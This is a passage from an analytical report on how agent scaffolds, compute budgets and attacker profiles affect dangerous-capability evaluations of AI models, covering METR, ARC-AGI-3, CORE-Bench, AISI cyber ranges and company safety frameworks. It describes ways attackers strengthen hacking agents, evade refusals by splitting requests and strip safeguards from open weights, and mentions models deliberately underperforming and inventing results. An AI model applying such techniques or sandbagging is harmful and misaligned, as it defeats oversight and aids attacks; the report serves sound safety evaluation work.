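### Why this does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good

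A bootstrap share shows which agent tends to come out ahead, but not by how much. An evaluator would see a result near 50% if Claude Code and ReAct were equally good and the test was precise, but could also see one if Claude Code was much better and the test was too noisy to detect it.

An inability argument is not weakened if the evaluator's scaffold is better than the shipped agent, so the evaluator only needs to show that it is not much worse. To do this, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as a time horizon 1.25 times as long as the scaffold's, and show that the shipped agent's advantage is very unlikely to exceed it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

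METR's percentages allow a rough version of the calculation. It uses D, the logarithm of the ratio of the shipped agent's time horizon to the time horizon in METR's scaffold, and assumes that D is roughly normally distributed across the bootstrap samples. Claude Code's share of 50.7% then puts its estimate of D about 0.02 standard errors above zero, and Codex's 14.5% puts its estimate about 1.06 standard errors below zero. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 1.64 standard errors above the estimate, so the limit is about 1.66 standard errors above zero for Claude Code and 0.59 for Codex.

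What those limits mean depends on the size of the standard error:

| Standard error of the ratio (invented figures) | Largest plausible advantage of Claude Code over ReAct | Largest plausible advantage of Codex over Triframe |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.1 | 1.17 times | 1.06 times |
| A factor of 1.5 | 1.96 times | 1.27 times |

METR's scaffolds would pass the test for both models at a margin of 1.25 with the smaller error but fail for both with the larger one, in which case Claude Code's time horizon could be almost twice as long as ReAct's. METR's time horizons for single agents have wide intervals, such as 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR notes that much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects different agents in similar ways, so the error in the ratio of two agents' time horizons is probably smaller than those intervals suggest.

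Two scaffolds can also have the same average score but different results on individual tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in two public scaffolds on 39 tasks. It scored 82.1% in both, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the tasks. Since an attacker can use more than one scaffold, an evaluator has a reason to run both even if their averages are equal.

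### ARC-AGI-3

Other comparisons have favoured the developer's methods by a wide margin. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's "Standard harness" and 99.9% with its "Provider Adapter harness".

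The two scaffolds differ in what they carry forward from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, the model has to select what to write in visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from it.

The two best scores came from different reasoning settings. A comparison at equal settings gives gaps of between 36 and 81 points:

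| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. On games the model solved in both scaffolds at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total. The Standard harness's worse results were therefore not due to lower spending.

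OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. According to OpenAI, the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

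Neither experiment used Codex. The gains came from features of OpenAI's API, which is open to customers who write their own scaffolds. An open-source agent with both features switched on might have done just as well. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore better evidence for matching the developer's recommended settings than for running its agent.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal conditions, and it now plans to report both scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

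### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team originally tested most models in CORE-Agent, an open scaffold that worked with any model. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code.

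*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The team then found faults in nine tasks. It checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of them by hand and counted them as correct, and dropped the ninth because the data it needed was no longer online. These corrections raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Comparing 42% with 95% would overstate the scaffold's effect, because 17 points of the difference came from these corrections.

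Other models gained less from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues, who include several members of the leaderboard team, later built a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. They fixed or removed tasks that had wrong reference answers or that an agent could solve by a shortcut, and added ten new ones.

| Model | Tasks | CORE-Agent | Developer's shipped agent |
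|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Original | 33% | Claude Code, 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 51% | Claude Code, 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 44% | Claude Code, 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 42% | Claude Code, 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Corrected | 82.1% | Claude Code, 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected | 100% | Claude Code, 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Corrected | 51.3% | Codex, 94.9% |

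For Opus 4.5, the gap between the two scaffolds shrank from 36 points on the original tasks to 8 on the corrected ones. Faulty tasks may explain part of the original gap, although the new tasks and any changes to the scaffolds could also have narrowed it. The original scores are also noisy. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists one run for each of these agents, and CORE-Agent's 9-point lead for Opus 4.1 amounts to four of the 45 tasks.

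On the corrected tasks, the Claude models ran with extended reasoning in Claude Code but without it in CORE-Agent, so those rows don't isolate the scaffold's effect. GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort in both scaffolds, so its 44-point gap is the clearest evidence of that effect in the table. The error ranges for its two scores are far apart.

Nadgir and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. GPT-5.4 got the answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent and 1% with Codex, where it nearly always worked from text or data. Using a figure was usually fine when the paper's code had run properly, but when the agent had given up on the code and fallen back on the figure, it was right only about half the time. Agents that repaired the specific fault in a paper's code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents repaired the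 fault in 82% of cases with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent.

These are failures of method, but an evaluator who saw only the score could easily have mistaken them for a lack of ability. GPT-5.4 could complete each of the 39 tasks in at least one of the scaffolds that Nadgir and colleagues tried.

### An early case at OpenAI

Developers have known about this problem since at least January 2025, when OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reported that o3-mini solved 61% of SWE-bench Verified in an internal scaffold made for editing and debugging files. In the open-source scaffold Agentless, it solved 39%, less than the older model o1, which solved 48%. For the internal scaffold, OpenAI also used a slightly earlier version of o3-mini, averaged over four attempts instead of five, and treated empty answers differently, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of 22 points.

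OpenAI cited o3-mini's performance on SWE-bench Verified when it rated the model's risk from autonomy as "Medium" instead of "Low". The case for that rating would have been much weaker if OpenAI had tested the model only with Agentless.

In another part of the same assessment, OpenAI used "a simple tool harness written for OpenAI o1" to test whether o3-mini could acquire resources such as computing power, and concluded that the model had not passed the main tasks. OpenAI describes all such results as lower bounds because better scaffolds could raise them substantially. But an internal scaffold had added 22 points on one test, so failure with a simple scaffold on the next is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

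### Computer-use agents

There is much less evidence on computer-use agents. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won the card game Slay the Spire with Codex's computer-use feature, which shows that the agent can operate a game through its screen. But without a run of the same model in another scaffold, we can't tell how much Codex contributed.

The closest thing to a comparison is MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks in spreadsheets, on which Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is 16 tasks against 8, so chance could explain some of the difference. An agent can also build a spreadsheet by writing code instead of using a mouse, so the result may be weak evidence about computer use. Still, the scores suggest that two products from one developer can differ in performance by a factor of two with the same model, and an evaluator who picked ChatGPT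 because it has more users would have picked the weaker agent.

### What separates the cases

Task length does not fully explain when shipped agents do better. They had no clear advantage on METR's suite, which includes tasks that take a skilled person many hours. But Codex beat CORE-Agent by 44 points on CORE-Bench, which leaves out papers whose code takes more than 45 minutes to run.

Context management explains the ARC-AGI-3 results well. The agent learns the rules of a game gradually, so it loses much of what it has learned if the scaffold discards its reasoning. Compaction doesn't always help, though. When METR tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, which METR had spent much more time improving. Compaction probably matters most when the alternative is to delete the history.

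METR suspects that Claude Code and Codex did not do better in its tests partly because they are designed for interactive use. Their makers expect a user to check in, answer questions and correct a bad plan, but METR's tasks have no user. When Codex offered to continue, an attacker at the keyboard could have accepted. A fully automated test may therefore understate what a shipped agent can do for the person using it.

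The evidence for co-training is mixed. The leaderboard team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, which would explain why Opus 4.5 gained so much there when Opus 4.1 did not. But Opus 4.6, a later model, solved every corrected task in CORE-Agent, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the models OpenAI names after Codex, did worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold. If co-training were the main cause, both models should have done better in their developers' own agents than in these other scaffolds. The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions limit more capable models, but this fits poorly with Opus 4.6's perfect score.

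A better test of co-training would run two versions of a model, one from before its training in the developer's scaffold and one from after, in both that scaffold and a good public one. If co-training matters, the later version should improve on the earlier one by more in the developer's scaffold than in the public one. Only developers have the earlier versions, so outsiders can't easily run this test.

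The quality of the other scaffold may matter more than any of these factors. METR tries its scaffolds on a small development set, chooses one that suits the model and fixes spurious failures before the main test. ARC Prize's Standard harness and the original CORE-Agent were meant to treat all models alike, so nobody adapted them to a particular one. The developer's methods far outperformed those two scaffolds but did about as well as METR's. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, but it suggests that careful elicitation can make up for most of the developer's advantage.

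### What matching would require

An evaluator can meet this standard with any scaffold that scores at least as high as the shipped agent would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a practical way to aim for this. METR tries Claude Code and Codex on its development set, along with ReAct and Triframe, and uses the most suitable one in the main test. Running only the shipped agent would be a mistake, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would then have had a time horizon of less than an hour.

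The evaluator should also switch on the developer's recommended settings for retaining reasoning and managing context, even in a scaffold the developer didn't build. This takes little effort, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that leaving these settings off can lower a model's score more than any other single choice described here. For claims about automated AI research, the candidates have to include the internal agents that the company's researchers use.

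One weakness of this standard is that the developer sets it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and so have a strong reason to make their coding agents as good as possible, which will probably keep the standard for programming high. Developers face no such pressure to build agents that break into power stations or plan experiments with pathogens. A developer that never builds a good scaffold for those tasks could easily meet the standard and learn very little about what its model can do.

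## The case for matching the strongest plausible attacker

Someone who wants to break into a company's network will use whatever agent works best, whether it comes from GitHub, from the developer or from a friend. The inability argument is that no such attacker could get the harmful result out of the model. So the standard for the test should come from the threat model, which describes who might attack and how, rather than from which agents are public or on sale.

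The scores of public and shipped agents set a lower bound on R, the best score that the relevant actors could reach. A standard based on the attacker targets R itself, and it still sets a requirement in fields where nobody has published or sold a good scaffold.

The world's strongest hackers work for governments, and many of them could carry out a serious attack without an AI model, so releasing one does little to change what they can do. The relevant attacker is therefore the strongest one whose ability to do harm depends on the model. That may be a small criminal group or, as in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, a technical non-expert.

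### Writing down the attacker

Evaluators can't test against "the strongest plausible attacker" until they specify that attacker's abilities and resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or state them inconsistently. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The evaluator should write this description before the test. Otherwise, an evaluator who dislikes a high score can decide afterwards that no real attacker would have tried so hard.

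The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly suggests running the same model with different amounts of elicitation to see what different kinds of attackers would get from it. Attackers differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, in whether they know the field well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in how much computing they can pay for.

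For a scaffold test, the description needs at least five entries. This example uses an invented criminal group:

| Entry | The attacker (invented figures) | What the evaluator does to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Two good programmers who have never trained a model | Gives the scaffold work to people with at least that background |
| Engineering time | 300 hours | Spends 300 hours on development tasks, or shows that further work had stopped helping |
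| Compute | $50,000 | Raises the limits on each attempt as far as that money would allow |
| Access to weights | None | Tests a version that doesn't refuse, without fine-tuning it |
| Attempts | Unlimited on software the group can copy, one on a live network | Reports pass@k for the first kind of task and the single-attempt score for the second |

The fourth row includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because attackers can often get round refusals, for example by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Access to weights would make the group much more dangerous. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can't withdraw the model.

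OpenAI wrote a description of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an adversary who understood machine learning, had strong reinforcement learning infrastructure and could collect training data in the harmful field. The adversary had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-oss as this adversary would, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. The fine-tuned model still did worse overall than OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in biology and hacking. That result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

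The test matched the adversary's computing budget more closely than their engineering capacity. Wallace and colleagues looked only briefly at better scaffolds for hacking, and report that these were "minimally effective". Someone with a million dollars for computing could presumably also pay engineers to work on a scaffold for months, so the scaffolds in the test were probably weaker than what the adversary they described could build.

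### What $36 of computing can add

A far poorer attacker can also improve an agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imaginary adversary an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in an existing scaffold for CTF tasks. The adversary had a fixed amount of computing and no help from outside information or a stronger model. It could improve the agent in five ways:

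1. Make more attempts at each task.
2. Allow more rounds of action within an attempt.
3. Have the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure.
4. Fine-tune the model on its own successful runs.
5. Have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow and keep the versions that do better on development tasks.

All five rely on the fact that in hacking, unlike in many other fields, the attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The agent can tell whether it has the flag, so it can improve without an expert to judge its work.

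Wei and colleagues measured the gains on InterCode-CTF, a set of exercises from a high-school competition. Better agents had already surpassed early scores on these exercises. The researchers dropped 10 unsolvable tasks and used 54 for development and 36 for testing. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. With eight H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, the adversary could raise that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply repeating the attempt.

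Part of this gain comes from comparing several attempts with one. That is fair when the attacker can restart from the same position, as with a program copied onto their own machine. Against a live network, the attacker may get only one attempt and must make any improvements beforehand. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign still help, but they take more computing, so an attacker with a small compute budget gains less. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful runs improved results on the unseen tasks. Training longer on those runs made the model's attempts more alike, which can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts.

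The model was small and the tasks were easy, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current frontier models. The test's design is more applicable to them. It fixes the attacker's budget, lists the ways to use it, and plots the score against how much of the budget each one uses. Wei and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier evaluations, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none included the last three kinds of improvement. They say evaluators should at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

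### Paying outsiders to find a better agent

An evaluator's own team may miss an idea that an outsider would think of quickly. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to address this by opening the task to competition. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests in March 2025 in which outside teams entered AI agents alongside human players. The prize money came to $7,500.

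The first contest had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, which agents could work on without contacting another machine. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The best AI entry came 20th among 403 registered teams, in the top 5%.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder and had more than 8,000 teams. An agent called CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges and finished in roughly the top 10%. Palisade's best entry, which used Claude Code, solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an outside machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold for that. The entries may also have used different models, but Palisade's low score looks largely like a spurious failure. An evaluator with only Palisade's agents would have reported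 a quarter of CAI's score.

The work cost far more than the prize money. CAI's team had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, so even the whole prize fund would have paid the team only $15 an hour. But more engineering did not always produce more solutions. In the first contest, one entrant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code and solved 19 challenges, as many as CAI. Palisade's entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for CTF tasks, also solved 19. The 500 hours may have given CAI an advantage only in the second contest, where the tasks were hard enough to reveal differences between the agents.

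A contest can also miss skilled teams that choose not to enter. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted, although another company joined without an invitation. They suspect that such companies either already have customers or can prove their skill in other ways. Criminals and intelligence services have even less reason to show what they've built. A contest can therefore prove that an evaluator's score was too low, but if no entrant beats the score, that is weaker evidence that nobody could. Holding a contest before a model's release is also difficult, because the developer would have to give strangers access to the model. The idea has a precedent in government, as AISI announced a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds in November 2024.

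### Token budgets on cyber ranges

The amount of compute an attacker is assumed to have matters more now that models have learned to use it. AISI runs agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its average was still rising when the tokens ran out. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and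 a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attack. Agents also do better on shorter tasks when given larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For the latest models, the time horizon on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate grew from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

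A low token limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. This is a problem for inability arguments because the most harmful attacks tend to be long.

A larger token budget helps only if the scaffold can use it. The agents in AISI's 50-million-token tests relied on compaction to do this. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, but newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold. An evaluator can't match an attacker's token budget and scaffold separately.

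At current prices, almost any attacker could afford these budgets. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro; the last two are open-weight models. The hypothetical group with $50,000 could pay for about 588 runs with Opus 4.6. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, but that limit would be far too low for a test of what this group could do. AISI says the limit and its simple scaffold deliberately understate what models can achieve.

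Some curves do flatten, as GLM-5.2's did on "The Last Ones", where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A stall is better evidence of inability than a run that ended too soon, but AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better scaffold might help with long plans, and AISI made no special effort to find one for GLM-5.2.

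The ranges are easier than many real targets. They have no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. A complete run rules out an inability argument about small, poorly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, but it doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended company.

### What a state-sponsored group assembled

Evidence about real attackers is rare, but one case gives some idea of what a well-funded group builds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators made the main decisions.

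The group built its system around Claude Code, relied mostly on open-source security tools, and wrote its own code to connect them. The system could divide an operation among sub-agents and track progress over several days. Even a state-sponsored attacker started from a shipped agent and public tools, which is an argument for treating the other two standards as a reasonable first approximation to this one. But an evaluator who ran Claude Code unmodified would have left out the code the group added. Anthropic doesn't report how well unmodified Claude Code would have done on the same targets, so we can't tell how much that code helped.

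Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A group with better elicitation might have reduced this problem.

One case does not show that attackers never build anything more advanced. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and could describe only an operation it had caught. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show with confidence what the AI contributed.

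### Difficulties with the standard

The written description limits the test to the resources of a particular attacker. This partly answers the objection that the standard seems to have no upper limit, since an attacker can always spend another week or another thousand dollars. If the score stops rising before the attacker's budget runs out, further spending would probably add little. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model reach harder tasks.

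In some fields, a model's maximum performance is easy to find. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. Wallace and colleagues found that having gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its scores. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking.

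Where the curve is still rising, the evaluator has to extrapolate. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success on its hacking tasks by roughly the same number of points. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If an attacker could use 400 million tokens per attempt, three more doublings, the trend would give a score of about 46%. A developer whose danger threshold was 40% would then have to treat the model as dangerous even though it had never scored above 30% in testing. The trend might not hold that far, and AISI says that evaluators still need reliable ways to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones.

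Nobody has found a comparable trend for engineering time. An evaluator can plot the best development score against the hours spent on the scaffold, but one good idea may produce a jump after weeks without progress. The objection therefore still partly holds for engineering time, and a safety margin has to cover ideas the evaluator didn't think of.

Outsiders can't easily verify that an evaluator has matched a hypothetical attacker, whereas they could download and run a public agent. Developers also don't always say which attacker they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy 75% for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of threat actors, and noted that the policy could describe those resources in more detail. Some details may have to stay secret because, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out, detailed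 risk models often contain sensitive information about attackers and methods. But a developer could usually publish the budget, the hours and the number of attempts without helping attackers. Outsiders could then try to beat the reported score within those limits, which could refute the claim but not confirm it.

The cost of matching an attacker depends mostly on which attacker it is. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) puts the price of one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview at $12,500, or $125,000 for ten. That is $125 per million tokens, compared with 85 cents in AISI's estimate for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may well be more expensive, but the $12,500 estimate is probably much too high, since agents spend most of their tokens rereading earlier text, which developers usually charge for at a large discount. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on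 average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in its current suite would cost about $4,800.

Engineering time and training cost much more. A developer can spend a seven-figure sum on simulating an attacker, as OpenAI was prepared to do for gpt-oss, but most outside evaluators can't. An attacker also has to succeed against only one target, while the evaluator has to cover many tasks and repeat them. Evaluators will probably remain unable to match some attackers, such as nation states. A cheaper test isn't more informative about those attackers just because a better one is too expensive, so the evaluator should limit the inability claim to weaker attackers and rely on something else, such as safeguards or secure weights, against stronger ones.

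Conversely, the standard may demand too much, because laboratories know their models better than criminals do. GTG-1002's trouble with invented results gives this concern some support. If an evaluator elicits more than any attacker could, the developer may needlessly withhold or restrict a useful model. That is a real harm, although eliciting too little would usually be worse.

Attackers have advantages too, however. The most thorough testing tier that AISI described in October 2024 took several weeks, while attackers can keep working for as long as a model is available. There are also many attackers, and only one has to succeed. AISI wrote then that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit what a well-motivated actor could. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability in some models than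 pre-release tests had found. These third parties knew less about the models than the developers did, but they had more time and different ideas.

If the threat model concerns beginners, the evaluator can lower some of the entries. AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users, so that the test reflects their mistakes. This is sensible for prompts but less so for scaffolds, because a beginner who can't write an agent can still download or buy one. The skill entry for the scaffold should therefore describe the best builder who is likely to share their work with beginners.

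## What company policies and official codes require

Policy writers have mostly combined the three standards instead of choosing between them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model needs special safeguards, refers to attackers and to available scaffolds in a single sentence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The main official text is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety and security chapter has an appendix on elicitation. Google DeepMind revised its own policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025.

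| Text | Public agents | Developer's own agents | Attackers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "best presently-available scaffolds" | Highest-capability settings | "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" | Company policy |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No standard | No standard | Some risk tiers name a type of attacker | Official framework under California law |
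| EU Code of Practice | Those already used with similar models, under some conditions | Those planned for the model | Misuse actors relevant to the risk | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No separate standard | No separate standard | Systems that people are likely to build | Company policy |

### OpenAI's wording

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the AI model. It therefore runs the model at its highest-capability settings, uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and puts it in the best scaffolds available. Other measures depend on how much access attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, the evaluators should also fine-tune the model, as they did for gpt-oss.

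The method can fall short of the goal, because an attacker who can build something better than any available scaffold will get more out of the model than the test did. It's also unclear to whom the scaffolds have to be available. If the phrase means available to the public, OpenAI has adopted the public standard, but if it means available to OpenAI, the company's internal agents also count. The difference can be large. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 22 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in the company's internal scaffold than in the open-source Agentless.

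OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical, and the adversary can change with the threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice" with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one. A test in which novices fail is therefore little evidence of whether a model reaches Critical. In hacking, the High threshold describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, but not who is using it. The matching tier in the Frontier Governance Framework adds that the model gives a substantial advantage to "small organizations", but it doesn't specify their skill, money or time.

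The Preparedness Framework's wording fits AI self-improvement badly because the threat may not involve an adversary. A model reaches High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The developer's internal agents are the natural standard here, as they are for any claim about automated AI research. The framework doesn't state this explicitly, although it requires testing of important internal agents that substantially advance the frontier.

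### How a weak scaffold could escape notice

Testing under the Preparedness Framework has two stages. Every covered model first goes through automated "scalable evaluations". Each evaluation has a preset score that would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If no result reaches its preset score, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for the second stage, "deep dives", which include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organizations.

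A poor scaffold does the most damage in the automated stage, because the resulting low score makes a deep dive less likely, and an expert might have noticed the fault during one. The committee can still question the method, since OpenAI says its decisions take the robustness of the results into account, but a low score gives the committee less reason to do so.

OpenAI would probably test again if it released a much better agent of its own, because the Preparedness Framework covers new agentic systems that advance the frontier and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. But if an outsider built a better scaffold, OpenAI would not have deployed anything new, and its only relevant promise is to monitor elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

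### The lower-bound clause

Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. It says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments. In the earlier notation, OpenAI accepts that R, the best score the relevant actors could get, may be higher than O, the score in the test.

That's correct, but a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that R is below the danger threshold T, and a lower bound can't show that. The Preparedness Framework has no buffer for gains from better scaffolds, unlike the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

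I think the objection mostly stands, although OpenAI could make two reasonable replies. One is that its thresholds already include the buffer. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 40% and the committee starts to worry at 20%, the evaluator has 20 points to spare. The other is that expert judgement may be better than a buffer whose size nobody can justify. But an outsider can't check either reply. The Preparedness Framework doesn't give scores for its automated tests or explain how OpenAI chooses them, so "we incorporate this uncertainty" could mean a buffer of 20 points or none.

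For models that might underperform on purpose, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. An evaluator could treat a weak scaffold the same way.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to answering the objection. It repeats the lower-bound clause but adds that OpenAI uses "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also says that some evaluations can "help rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound can help rule that out only if the safety margin is at least as large as the elicitation gap, and OpenAI doesn't say how large the margin is or how it would estimate the gap.

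OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It took a similar position in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its model Astra. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

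This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is incapable. But it only helps when the evaluators are in doubt. Astra's early results were strong enough to raise doubt. If a model scores 5% because of a bad scaffold, the evaluators may have no doubts and could rule out a capability that the model has.

### An unfinished revision

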